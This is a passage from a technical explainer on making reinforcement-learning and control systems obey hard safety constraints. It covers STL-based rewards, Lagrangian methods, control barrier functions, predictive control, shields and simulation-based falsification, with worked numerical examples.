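The tube settles some choices in advance. In one task, a spacecraft must pass through either of two separate regions. A single ball or box that fits inside the permitted space can lie in only one of them, so the choice is made before the learner has tried either. The three tasks were:

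| Task | Main requirements | Computing the tube | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, 35 s | Stay in one region from 15 to 20 s, reach another between 33 and 35 s, avoid two obstacles | About 1 minute | About 1 hour |
| Cart with pole, 20 s | Swing the pole up within 5 s and keep it up, hold the cart in one region from 10 to 12 s and in another from 18 to 20 s | About 25 seconds | About 15 minutes |
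| Spacecraft, 15 s | Pass through one of two regions between 7 and 8 s, reach a goal between 14 and 15 s, avoid an obstacle | 0.91 seconds | About 15 minutes |

For the spacecraft, the baseline was a controller given by an explicit formula, which needs no training and takes about a microsecond per step. Its torque commands exceeded the spacecraft's limit of 700 newton-metres, but the learned policy's could not because its actions were capped at that limit. The comparison with other methods lists the features each supports, such as the full range of STL formulas and limits on force, but not how often each succeeds.

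The cart left its tube briefly between 10 and 12 seconds. Jagabathula and colleagues present its smooth recovery as an advantage over controllers that break down completely outside the tube, but acknowledge that even a brief exit could mean a collision. The tube can be narrower than the formula requires, so a trajectory that leaves it may still satisfy the formula, but the proof of compliance no longer applies.

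The reward permits such exits because the return sums it over time, so steps near the centre can make up for steps outside the tube. When the tube is a box, as it was for the cart, the reward at each step also sums the margins in every dimension, so a well-balanced pole can make up for a cart in the wrong place.

### How averaging softens the constraint

Even if the robustness score measured each run perfectly, reinforcement learning could still select a policy that sometimes breaks the rule, because it maximizes the average score over runs. Suppose one policy scores +10 on nine runs out of ten and −1, a violation, on the tenth. Its average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9. A second policy never breaks the rule but scores only +0.5 on every run, so its average is 0.5. Maximizing the average selects the first policy.

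Maximizing the average score would still favor the first policy at a far higher failure rate. If that policy fails with probability p, its average score is 10(1 − p) − p, which exceeds 0.5 as long as p is below 9.5/11, or about 86%. When the score is used as a reward, a large margin on one run can offset a violation on another. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues chose not to maximize the expected score.

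Controllers with the same average robustness score can fail at different rates. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) used an ordinary reward to train a throttle controller for a simulated F-16, then made two versions of it, each with a different filter that corrects its commands. In their hardest setting, the aircraft had to be within 2% of its target speed for the last 5 seconds. Both versions had an average score of 0.017 over 20 flights, but one met the requirement on 75% of flights and the other on 95%. In an easier setting, the version with the higher average, 0.021 against 0.020, failed on one flight, while the other never failed. Choosing by average score would therefore have selected the version that failed, though a single flight is weak evidence of a real difference between the two.

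### Capping the score

A designer can limit the reward for a good run by replacing every score above a cap c with c. With a cap of 0.5, the first policy's average falls to 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, so training now selects the policy that always complies. With a cap of 2, the first policy's average would be 1.7, and training would still select it.

The cap c works if some policy can reach it on every run. No policy's average score can exceed c, and the average equals c only if the policy reaches the cap with probability 1, so the best policies never break the rule. But the designer usually does not know beforehand what margin is achievable. A very low cap is more likely to be reachable, though it gives the learner little incentive to stay well within the limit.

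Capping can also rank imperfect policies in a questionable order. With a cap close to zero, a policy that breaks the rule by 0.01 on half its runs averages about −0.005. A policy that breaks it by 1 on one run in 100 averages about −0.01, so it ranks lower even though it complies far more often. That order makes sense if the depth of a violation matters more than its frequency, but whether it does can't be determined from the formula.

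### Rewarding satisfaction only

With the final reward of 1 for compliance and 0 for failure, the two policies in the example average 0.9 and 1. The policy that always complies now ranks higher, whatever margins the two achieve. But a narrow failure again earns no credit, and a run that clears an obstacle by 1 mm earns the same as one that clears it by a metre.

Adding a small bonus for the margin restores some guidance, but also some of the trade-off between margin and compliance. Suppose a compliant run earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.1, and a failed run earns 0. A policy that earns the full bonus whenever it complies can fail on up to 9% of runs and still have a higher average reward than one that always complies but never earns a bonus, since 0.91 × 1.1 is just above 1. Halving the bonus roughly halves this failure rate.

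### Checking the trained policy separately

No reward guarantees that the trained policy will satisfy the formula, so the safest approach is to use the reward only for training and judge the finished policy by the original formula, as Singh and Saha did. A designer can also save policies at several points during training and keep the one that satisfies the formula most often, even if another has a higher average reward. The designer can then choose any reward, including one that is smooth or stricter than necessary, without changing what counts as a violation.

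### Which methods offer a guarantee?

The published methods prove different things, and none of them proves that training will produce a policy that always complies:

| Method | What the paper proves | What it reports about trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Nothing about the trained policy | Success in 10 of 10 toast trials |
| Balakrishnan and Deshmukh | Nothing about the trained policy | Balancing times and rewards, but no satisfaction rates |
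| Singh and Saha | Properties of the score, such as smoothness | Safety in 99 or 100 of 100 runs on each of five robots |
| Adalat and Belardinelli | The monitor computes the formula's value correctly | Task completion and speed of learning |
| Gómez Ruiz and colleagues | Nothing about the trained policy | Average rewards, and satisfaction rates for the car |
| Jagabathula and colleagues | Any trajectory inside the tube satisfies the formula | Example trajectories, but no satisfaction rates |
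| Bozkurt and colleagues | A policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1 | Satisfaction rates over 100 runs |

The last guarantee comes closest to a hard constraint, but it applies only when the return is 1, which requires the machine to give the full reward from the first step onwards. For "rise above 3, then fall below −3", the machine gives the full reward only after both have happened, so even a policy that always succeeds has a return below 1. The guarantee therefore cannot apply to the paper's test tasks, which all include this sequence.

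A return slightly below 1 guarantees much less, because the machine divides the reward among deadlines. In the version with exact measurements, each step outside the region starts a new deadline, which gets half of the reward still reserved for later departures. The tenth deadline gets 1/1,024 of the reward, so missing it violates the formula but reduces the future reward by less than 0.1%.

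## How is a controller designed to obey a hard constraint?

Designers can keep a safety requirement separate from the reward. The weakest methods limit the average amount of violation. Stronger ones check each command before the machine carries it out, or allow only plans that satisfy the whole formula.

### A weight that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the expected cost may be at most d, is to subtract λ × (cost − d) from the return. The weight λ works like a penalty weight, except that the algorithm changes it during training:

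new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)).

The step size η determines how fast the weight λ changes. Suppose a quadcopter may spend at most 2 seconds per flight above 3 m on a low battery, and η = 0.1. If recent flights averaged 7 seconds, λ rises by 0.5. If they averaged 1 second, λ falls by 0.1. The update takes the maximum with zero because a negative λ would reward violations. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which gives the Lagrangian method its name.

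*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that always follows a best policy for the current weights. The paper proves that over an endless run, with probability 1, the agent meets every limit on average. The agent's average reward also comes close to the best possible, and a smaller η guarantees a smaller gap.

The proof assumes that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. A limit of zero violations fails this condition because no policy can have fewer than zero. At that limit, the weight λ also rises with every violation and never falls, because the cost is never negative.

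Any higher limit still restricts only the average violation time per flight. Four flights without a violation lower λ by 0.8 in total. If λ is then low enough that violations increase the total reward, the quadcopter may break the rule for 10 seconds on the fifth flight, which raises λ by 0.8. This cycle can repeat forever with an average of exactly 2 seconds of violation per flight.

### A policy that no weights single out

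For some CMDPs, no fixed weights lead to the right policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that monitors three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2 it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1, at least a third in R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0.

The agent can solve the problem by choosing each of its two permitted moves with probability 1/2 at every step. It then spends a third of its time in each place. It cannot spend more time in R0 because it must spend the remaining two thirds in the other two places.

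Now replace the two requirements with weights, so that a step in R0 earns 1, a step in R1 earns λ₁ and a step in R2 earns λ₂. The best policy depends on the weights:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R0 whenever it can and spends half its time there. The other half is too little for R1 and R2.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent does best by staying in that place forever.
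- If one weight is 1 and the other is lower, the agent never visits the place with the lower weight.
- If both weights are 1, every step earns the same, so all policies tie.

The coin-toss policy is optimal only in the last case, where a policy that stays in R1 forever is also optimal. The same difficulty arose with the delivery robot at a penalty of 40, where every mixture of its two routes had the same return.

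Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the weights part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for many combinations of weights. After training, the weights keep changing as the agent acts, and each one measures how far the agent has fallen short of the time it must spend in one place. In their experiment, the weights changed every 10 steps with η = 0.5. Ten steps spent outside R1 raise λ₁ by 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, and ten steps in R1 lower it by 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.33. Once λ₁ is above both 1 and λ₂, the agent stays in R1 until λ₁ falls again.

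At any moment, the agent followed a policy that either always stayed in R1 or always left it. Neither policy solves the problem on its own, but the agent spent an average of a third of its time in R1 over 1,000 stretches of 10 steps each. An ordinary Lagrangian method, which keeps retraining a single policy, also switched back and forth but reacted much more slowly. In one run, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 stretches, but the policy did not change until about 390,000.

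In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The method suits monitoring because an agent that neglects a region can make up the time later, whereas a car cannot make up for a collision.

### Training that ends at the wrong moment

Ordinary Lagrangian training can also fail to settle on a single policy. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker this way to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Progress looked steady when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which ignored the limit, and lying on the ground, which obeyed the limit but didn't move it forward. The final policy therefore depended on when training stopped.

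The standard theory guarantees only that the average of all the policies during training approaches the solution. This guarantee is of little use with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour.

A simpler problem shows why the policy and the weight keep changing in response to each other. Each update moves one number, x, in the direction that reduces the product xy, and another, y, in the direction that increases it. The solution is x = y = 0. But with a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the pair's distance from the solution by about 1.005, so the pair spirals outwards and the distance doubles about every 140 updates.

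ReLOAD replaces each slope in the update with twice the current slope minus the previous one. This bends the path inwards, but only if both the policy and the weight use the new rule. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that the last policy then approaches the solution, provided the algorithm can directly adjust how often the agent takes each action in each state. Neural networks do not allow this, so the evidence for them is experimental. ReLOAD makes the final policy more dependable, but the limit still applies to an average.

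### Limiting how fast a margin can shrink

Preventing the next violation requires a rule for the next command. A control barrier function provides one if the designer knows how commands affect the machine. It assigns each state a number h, which is zero or more in the permitted states, and the controller must obey the inequality

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h can fall quickly far from the limit but cannot fall at the limit, where h = 0.

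Suppose a quadcopter must not rise above 3 m, and its commands set its climbing speed directly. Let h be 3 minus the altitude in metres, and let α(h) = h. The inequality then limits the climbing speed, in metres per second, to 3 minus the altitude. The quadcopter may climb at up to 2 m/s when it is at 1 m, but only up to 0.1 m/s at 2.9 m. The margin shrinks by at most 63% each second, so it never reaches zero. If the quadcopter starts at 3.5 m, it must descend at 0.5 m/s or faster.

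The function h is a control barrier function only if, in every state, at least one command satisfies the inequality. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) states the central theorem that a machine stays in the permitted set forever if it starts there and always obeys the inequality.

Designers often use the inequality to filter the commands of another controller, such as a neural network trained with rewards. The filter outputs the permitted command closest to the requested one. At 2.2 m, it would leave a command to climb at 0.5 m/s unchanged and reduce a command to climb at 1.5 m/s to 0.8 m/s. This calculation is a quadratic program (it minimizes a squared difference under linear constraints), which a computer can solve fast enough for real-time control.

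A real quadcopter controls its thrust, which changes its climbing speed only gradually. A high-order barrier function handles this by applying the same kind of inequality twice, first to h and then to the margin by which h satisfies the first inequality. The guarantee holds only if the quadcopter satisfies the first inequality at the start. A quadcopter at 2.9 m that is climbing at 5 m/s is still below its limit, but the guarantee does not cover it because it is going too fast to stop in time.

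### Merging several constraints

A machine usually has several constraints, and it may be able to satisfy each one alone but not all of them at once. For example, a car may have to brake at 6 m/s² or more to keep its distance from the car in front, and at 4 m/s² or less to keep its distance from the truck behind.

Constraints joined by "or" need different treatment because the machine has to satisfy only one of them. For example, a robot that must stay outside a rectangle has to be left of it, right of it, above it or below it. The maximum of the four barrier functions describes this rule exactly, but its slope changes abruptly at the corners, which makes the filter's commands change abruptly too.

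Molnar and Ames smooth these jumps with the log-sum-exp function. They first replace every hᵢ with e^(κhᵢ), where κ has the same role as β in the earlier formulas. "Or" adds the results. "And" adds their reciprocals and takes the reciprocal of the sum. A logarithm at the end turns the result back into an ordinary margin. The formula "A and (B or C)" becomes

h = −(1/κ) ln( 1/e^(κh_A) + 1/(e^(κh_B) + e^(κh_C)) ) − b/κ.

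The smoothed "or" can count unsafe positions as safe, and the buffer b corrects for this. In the rectangle example, κ is 2. At a corner, two of the four functions are zero, so the merged function should also be zero, but without a buffer it is about (ln 2)/2, or 0.35, which would let the robot cut the corner. A buffer of ln 4 is large enough to keep the robot out of the rectangle everywhere. Molnar and Ames chose ln 2 because only two sides meet at each corner. With this buffer, the boundary is almost exact at the corners, and the robot stays about 0.35 units away from the middle of each side. In their simulation, the robot went around the obstacle and reached its goal.

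Merging produces a single inequality, but it does not guarantee that any command satisfies it. If the car cannot satisfy both braking requirements, merging them doesn't help. Molnar and Ames therefore call the merged function a candidate, and prove that it is a valid barrier function only under a condition that rules out such conflicts. Their definition also allows commands of any size, but real brakes and motors have limits.

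### Barrier functions for deadlines

A barrier function can also enforce a deadline if the permitted set shrinks over time. Suppose a robot is 4 m outside a region and must enter it within 2 seconds. Let h be its distance inside the region, so that h = −4 at the start, and use the barrier function h + 5 − 3t, where t is the time in seconds. The function's value starts at 1. To keep that value from becoming negative, the robot must enter the region within about 1.7 seconds, which is before the deadline.

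In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) build such functions automatically from STL formulas. Neural networks choose the settings, including how fast each permitted set shrinks and how strictly the filter applies each inequality. The filter, called BarrierNet, is the controller's last layer, so the networks learn with its corrections in place, which avoids a mismatch between training and use.

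The method excludes formulas that contain "or", "until", or one temporal operator inside another, such as "eventually always". This excludes the altitude rule, because an implication is a form of "or". The regions that the robot has to reach by a deadline must have smooth, outward-curving edges, like those of circles and ellipses. The designer must also know the robot's dynamics, and the task must be possible from every starting position.

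In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, a robot had to enter one region within 2 seconds and another between 2 and 5 seconds while avoiding two obstacles. They ran each controller from 10 starting positions. With an earlier version of BarrierNet, which kept the strictness of each inequality fixed during a run, some trajectories went through an obstacle. All 10 trajectories satisfied the formula with the new version, which also succeeded from all 10 starting positions in a harder task where the robot had to steer like a wheeled vehicle.

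A robot with a barrier filter can still hit an obstacle if the theorem's assumptions fail. The theorem applies only if the filter finds a valid command at every moment. The networks are trained to keep one available, but training does not guarantee it. The theorem also assumes that the filter updates continuously, whereas the simulated filter updated its command every 0.1 seconds, during which a robot moving at 5 m/s travels half a metre. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of an untrained version to this delay, and leave the delay, disturbances and errors in the robot's model to future work.

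*Disturbance Rejection Control under Nested Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Peng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fills two of these gaps. Its barrier functions can express one temporal operator inside another. It also proves that its controller satisfies the formula despite disturbances the designer does not know in advance, and supports the proof with simulations.

### Planning with the formula as a constraint

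A filter corrects one command at a time, so it can keep a robot from hitting an obstacle but leave it stuck in front of one. A model predictive controller instead plans a sequence of commands, carries out the first, measures the new state and plans again. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) uses an STL formula as a constraint on every plan.

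They give each predicate a switch z for each time step, which is 1 if the predicate is satisfied and 0 if it is not. Two inequalities connect the switch to the predicate's value μ:

μ ≤ Mz − ε and −μ ≤ M(1 − z) − ε.

M is a very large number and ε is a very small one. If z = 1, the second inequality forces μ to be at least ε, and the first has no effect because M is so large. If z = 0, the first inequality forces μ to be at most −ε. Logical operators can then be written as arithmetic, so "not z" becomes 1 − z. For the altitude rule, let z₁ mean "the charge is above 30%" and z₂ mean "the altitude is below 3 m". The rule becomes z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1 at every step.

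An optimizer then searches for the plan with the best balance of energy use and speed among those that satisfy these inequalities and fit the model of how the machine moves. The clearest difference from a reward is that no gain in energy or speed can make up for a violation, because the optimizer excludes every plan that violates the formula.

The disadvantage is the amount of computation. With two predicates and 100 steps, the optimizer must set 200 switches, and the general problem is NP-hard, so solving times can grow very quickly. If the predicates and the machine's dynamics are linear, formulas made only of "and" and "always" are much easier because they need no switches.

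Raman and colleagues measured solving times on a laptop for a formula that nests one "eventually" inside another, over a horizon of 30 steps. The optimizer took 0.2 seconds just to make the formula true and nearly 4 minutes to reach a robustness score of 0.1. The steps were 0.025 seconds apart, so even the faster version could not have produced a new plan at every step.

Later researchers have reduced these times. *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic* (Kurtz and Lin, 2021) gives a larger encoding of the problem that optimizers can nevertheless solve faster, by several orders of magnitude in some grid-world simulations. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides a long formula into consecutive shorter ones, and the controller plans for one at a time. Each plan must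 end in a state from which the robot can still complete the rest.

### When the model's predictions are wrong

Raman and colleagues proved that their controller satisfies a rule such as "always return within ten seconds" forever if the optimizer finds a plan at every step and the controller has an exact forecast of all disturbances. The second condition is unrealistic outdoors, where nobody can predict every gust of wind.

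A known bound on the disturbances is a more realistic requirement. If wind can push a quadcopter up by at most 0.2 m before the next correction, a plan that stays below 2.8 m keeps the quadcopter below 3 m. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bahari Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for linear systems. A predictive controller brings the machine to a goal region while avoiding forbidden ones, and a second controller then keeps it there.

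Other drivers' behavior is harder to bound, because a car that plans for everything they might do may never move. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, instead sample possible trajectories for the surrounding vehicles and require the plan to satisfy the formula in every sample. They then check the plan on new samples, and if it passes 299 of them without a failure, the probability of a violation is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. This is a chance constraint, and the bound holds only if real traffic follows the same distribution as the samples.

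### Replacing unsafe actions

Runtime assurance hands control to a trusted backup when danger is near. Miller and colleagues point out that a popular method for deciding when to switch is unsafe. This method simulates the experimental controller a short time ahead and switches if the simulation reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 35 m away, and its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². A simulation of the next second ends 15 m short of the obstacle, so the car does not switch to the backup. But stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 m, so the backup can already no longer prevent a crash.

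The safe method is to switch to the backup before the car leaves the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can always keep it safe. This can be more cautious than necessary. If the experimental controller was about to steer around the obstacle, the car could have continued safely at 35 m, even though a backup that only brakes could not have saved it.

A shield blocks every action that leads to a state from which no policy can stay safe, and lets the learner choose freely among the others. To identify the unsafe actions, the designer has to treat the environment as an opponent and solve the resulting game, which requires a model of the environment and can take a lot of computation. Miller and colleagues add that a shield must stay in place after training. If the designer adds the shield only after training, the resulting policy may earn less reward than the best safe policy.

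The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it needs | What it then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting weights | Trial runs, and a policy that meets every limit with room to spare | Long-run averages within the limits |
| Barrier filter | Known dynamics, a permitted starting state and a valid command at every moment | The machine never leaves the permitted set |
| Predictive control with STL | A model, linear predicates, exact predictions and a plan at every step | The trajectory satisfies the formula |
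| Robust predictive control | Linear dynamics and bounded disturbances | The machine reaches and stays in its goal region and avoids forbidden ones |
| Switching to a backup | A backup controller and knowledge of the states it can recover from | The machine never enters an unsafe state |

### When no action complies

If no command satisfies every constraint, an optimizer returns no answer, but the controller of a moving car still has to issue a command. Good planning can make this situation rarer, for instance by requiring every plan for a quadcopter to end in a safe hover. If the optimizer fails at the next step, the quadcopter can finish the previous plan. This doesn't help if the surroundings have changed, as when another aircraft enters the space where the quadcopter was going to hover.

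The simplest remedy is to relax the formula slightly. Raman and colleagues suggest accepting a robustness score above −ε instead of above zero. But a single ε for the whole formula covers quantities with different units, which is also a problem for the robustness score in general. An ε of 0.2 could mean 20 cm of altitude or 20% of the battery.

Wu and Lyu give each requirement its own maximum relaxation. If a car should stay 2 m away from other vehicles and the maximum relaxation is 1 m, it may come closer than 2 m in an emergency, but never closer than 1 m. They chose not to let the planner extend deadlines or drop part of the formula, because a rule about distance should apply the whole time. The relaxed limit is still hard, so the planner can fail to find a solution.

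Wu and Lyu also consider who bears the consequences when a constraint is relaxed, since hard braking may protect a car's passengers but endanger the vehicle behind. They give every surrounding vehicle its own cost and look for plans in which no vehicle's cost can be lowered without raising another's. The planner minimizes one vehicle's cost while keeping the others below set limits, then repeats the calculation with different limits to find other such plans, and someone still has to choose among them.

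When a controller can't obey every rule, a priority order determines which ones it may violate. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle and can't make progress if it stays in its lane. The planner compares possible trajectories by how much they violate the most important rule, avoiding collisions, and considers each lower rule only to break ties. The best of the sample trajectories leaves the lane, passes the vehicle and returns. It ranks above one that makes a little more progress but never returns to the lane.

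The standard way to compute such a plan is to solve one optimization problem per rule. The planner first minimizes violation of the top rule, then holds that minimum fixed while it minimizes violation of the second rule, and so on. This takes a long time when there are many rules.

Halder and colleagues save time by rounding each violation to one of a few levels and packing the levels into one number. Suppose there are three rules, with violation levels a, b and c from 0 to 7. The number

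64a + 8b + c

ranks trajectories in strict order of priority, because the two lower rules together add at most 63. In general, no single number can do this for violations measured on a continuous scale. Rounding also prevents absurd choices, such as a car that waits behind the broken-down vehicle forever because passing it would reduce its clearance from the kerb by a millimetre. The designer has to decide how coarse the levels should be.

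This number resembles a reward with carefully chosen weights, but it keeps the priorities strict only when the planner compares single trajectories. If the planner averages over possible trajectories, it can trade a higher rule against a lower one. For example, a 1% chance of violating the top rule by one level adds only 0.64 to the expected total, less than a one-level violation of the lowest rule that is certain to happen.

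Sometimes a designer cannot rank every pair of rules. The rulebooks framework allows a partial order, so avoiding a collision can rank above both comfort and punctuality while those two remain unranked relative to each other. Halder and colleagues note that a planner may then find several trajectories that cannot be compared under this order, and it needs another rule to choose one.

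## How is a controller tested against a hard constraint?

The assumptions behind these design methods can fail, so engineers also test finished controllers in simulation. Falsification is a search for counterexamples, which are environment parameters w under which a controller violates its specification φ.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose a designer compares two controllers for a self-driving car in 1,000 settings of the weather, the road surface and the traffic. The first gets a return of 100 in 999 settings but crashes in the remaining one and gets −100. The second drives more slowly, never crashes, and gets 99 in every setting. The first controller has the higher average return, 99.8 compared with 99, because the crash lowers its average by only 0.2 points. If the requirement is that the car must not crash in any of the settings, the second controller passes and the first fails,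 regardless of its results in the other 999 settings.

A rare failure is also hard to find. Most parameters vary continuously, so a tester can't try every value. If failures fill one-thousandth of the permitted range, 100 random tests miss all of them about 90% of the time. A tester needs about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which takes 50 hours if each simulation lasts a minute.

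### Letting the score guide the search

The robustness score makes a better search possible. Suppose a quadcopter scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in crosswinds of 2, 4 and 6 metres per second. None of the three flights breaks the rule, but the score falls as the wind gets stronger, so 8 metres per second is a sensible next test. Falsification then becomes the problem of minimizing φ(w) over w, and the search can stop early if the score falls below zero. The tester has to be able to run the simulator but doesn't need to know the equations inside it.

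Simulated annealing is a common way to search for violations. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, describe a typical version. It changes the current setting slightly, runs the simulation, and moves to the new setting if the score is lower. If the score is higher by Δ, it still moves with probability e^(−Δ/T), which helps it escape local minima. The "temperature" T falls during the search, so moves to higher scores become rarer.

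Ghosh and colleagues object that searches of this kind do not use the information from earlier simulations. The objection fits simulated annealing, which keeps only its current setting and score, better than it fits CMA-ES, an evolutionary method they also mention, which shifts its sampling towards settings that have scored low.

### Estimating the score of untested settings

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results. For each untested setting w, the model gives an estimated score m(w) and a standard deviation σ(w), which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The designer supplies a kernel k(w, w′), which sets how closely the scores at two settings are expected to agree. Its value is typically high for similar settings and close to zero for very different ones.

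The formulas are simple after one exact measurement y at a setting w₁, if the model starts from an estimate of zero everywhere and the kernel's highest value is 1:

m(w) = k(w, w₁) · y and σ(w) = √(1 − k(w, w₁)²).

Suppose the quadcopter scored 0.8 in a wind of 4 metres per second. The kernel between winds of 4 and 5 metres per second is 0.9, so the estimate at 5 is 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The kernel between 4 and 10 is only 0.1, so the estimate at 10 is 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.99.

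The search next tests the setting with the smallest lower confidence bound,

l(w) = m(w) − √β · σ(w),

where β determines how much the uncertainty counts. With √β = 2, the bound is −0.15 at 5 metres per second and −1.91 at 10, so the stronger wind comes next. A bound can be low because the model predicts a failure or because it has little data nearby. The search therefore both follows up near misses and explores.

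### One model for each predicate

The usual kernels assume a smooth function, which a specification's score generally is not, so Ghosh and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian process to each predicate. This takes no extra simulations, because one trajectory gives a value for every predicate. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute a lower bound lᵢ(w) for each predicate μᵢ.
2. Put these bounds in place of the predicates in the formula's tree of minima and maxima, which gives a lower bound on φ(w).
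3. Simulate the setting where this combined bound is lowest.
4. Measure every predicate on the new trajectory and update its model.

The second step works because a minimum or maximum never falls when one of its inputs rises. If every lᵢ is at or below the true value of its predicate, the combined bound is at or below the true score. The third step is a search, but it uses the fitted models instead of the simulator, so each evaluation takes little compute.

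Take the formula μ₁ ∨ (μ₂ ∧ μ₃), whose score is max(μ₁, min(μ₂, μ₃)), and three candidate settings:

| Setting | l₁ | l₂ | l₃ | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

The algorithm tests setting B. Setting C has the two lowest bounds in the table, but a positive μ₁ is enough to satisfy the formula, and in C even the pessimistic value of μ₁ is positive.

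For a negated predicate, the pessimistic value is the upper bound of μ with its sign changed. If the model's bounds on μ are 0.1 and 0.5, then −μ lies between −0.5 and −0.1, and the pessimistic value is −0.5. Negating the lower bound instead would give −0.1 and could hide a counterexample. The paper's algorithm lists only lower bounds, but its appendix also defines upper bounds, so the correction is easy to make.

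The algorithm runs until it has used up its simulations, then returns the lowest score it found. It can also stop if the combined bound is above zero for every permitted w. Ghosh and colleagues then count the controller as verified, with a stated probability and under assumptions about the predicates.

### Why a single model can miss the minimum

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the benefit of separate models with the function

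max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65)

for w between 0 and 10. Its lowest point is where sine and cosine are equal and both negative, at w = 5π/4, or about 3.93. Both are −0.707 there, so the score is about −0.057. The score is negative only between about 3.85 and 4.00, which is 1.6% of the range. It also dips towards the right-hand end, but only to about 0.11, so a search that settles there finds no counterexample.

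The minimum lies at a kink, because the function follows the cosine on one side and the sine on the other. This is common for a maximum of two functions, and it makes a smooth model least accurate near the minimum, which is the point the search is trying to find. In the example that Ghosh and colleagues plot, the true minimum lies outside the single model's 95% confidence band.

Each of the 15 trials used 5 random starting measurements and 50 rounds of search. With separate models for sine and cosine, the search settled on the minimum in about 5 rounds in every trial. With a single model, it took more than 35 rounds, and in 5 trials it never found the minimum.

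### Tests on simulated machines

The first machine was the braking car, which starts 5 m from the obstacle at 3 m/s. It can brake at up to 3 m/s², so it needs only 1.5 m to stop. The danger comes from its sensor, whose 100 readings can each place the obstacle anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 m from the start.

Ghosh and colleagues gave each method 250 simulations and repeated the experiment 10 times. Bayesian optimization over all 100 readings found the most counterexamples, and random testing found the fewest. A version that compressed the readings into fewer dimensions fell between the two and did worse with more compression. The worst collision overshot the obstacle by an average of 1.4 cm with Bayesian optimization over all the readings and 0.7 cm with random testing.

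Random testing probably did badly because independent errors tend to cancel. The car is misled when the sensor keeps reporting the obstacle as farther away than it is, but fewer than one random sequence in 3,000 has an average reading above 5.1 m.

The second machine was a simulated robot arm, with a controller trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Six parameters could vary: two coordinates of the target, two shifts in the arm's position and two in its velocity. The paper describes the two predicates, joined by "or", as the smallest distance to the target and the total rotation. Taken literally, these are never negative, so no run could score below zero. The predicates need thresholds and the opposite signs:

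- μ₁ = permitted distance − smallest distance to the target
- μ₂ = permitted rotation − total rotation

The score max(μ₁, μ₂) is then negative only if the arm both misses the target and rotates too much.

The third was the car in the valley. With thresholds added, its score is max(μ₁, min(μ₂, μ₃)), where

- μ₁ = time limit − time taken to reach the goal
- μ₂ = permitted distance − greatest distance from the start
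- μ₃ = permitted velocity deviation − largest deviation.

For the arm and the valley car, each method had 200 simulations, and Ghosh and colleagues again repeated the experiment 10 times. These are the average worst scores:

| Test | Separate models | Single model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | −0.128 | −0.121 | Not given |
| Valley car, PPO controller | −0.54 | −0.39 | −0.04 |

For the arm, separate models consistently found more counterexamples, but their worst counterexample was only slightly worse than the single model's. Random testing found none in 3 of the 10 runs. Separate models had a much larger advantage for the valley car. A second controller, trained with a different algorithm, gave a similar but weaker result.

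The random-testing score for the valley car, printed as −0.04379, may be a misprint. Ghosh and colleagues cite it to support their finding that the single model did worse than random testing, but the single model's −0.39 is a much worse failure than −0.04. A value of −0.4379 would fit their argument. The separate models would still have the lowest score, but their lead over random testing would be much smaller.

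The number of counterexamples is also an imperfect measure. The algorithm keeps returning to the region with the lowest bound, so 50 counterexamples may be slight variations of one failure. A few different failures would be more useful to a designer who wants to repair the controller.

### Cheaper simulations

Bayesian optimization reduces the number of simulations, but each one may still be slow. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) combines an accurate simulator with one or two that need less compute. Its model treats the accurate simulator's score as a multiple of a lower-compute simulator's score plus a correction, which it learns from settings run on both. In each round, the search estimates how much a test would reveal about the location of the worst setting, divides that by the compute the simulator needs, and picks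 the setting and simulator with the highest ratio.

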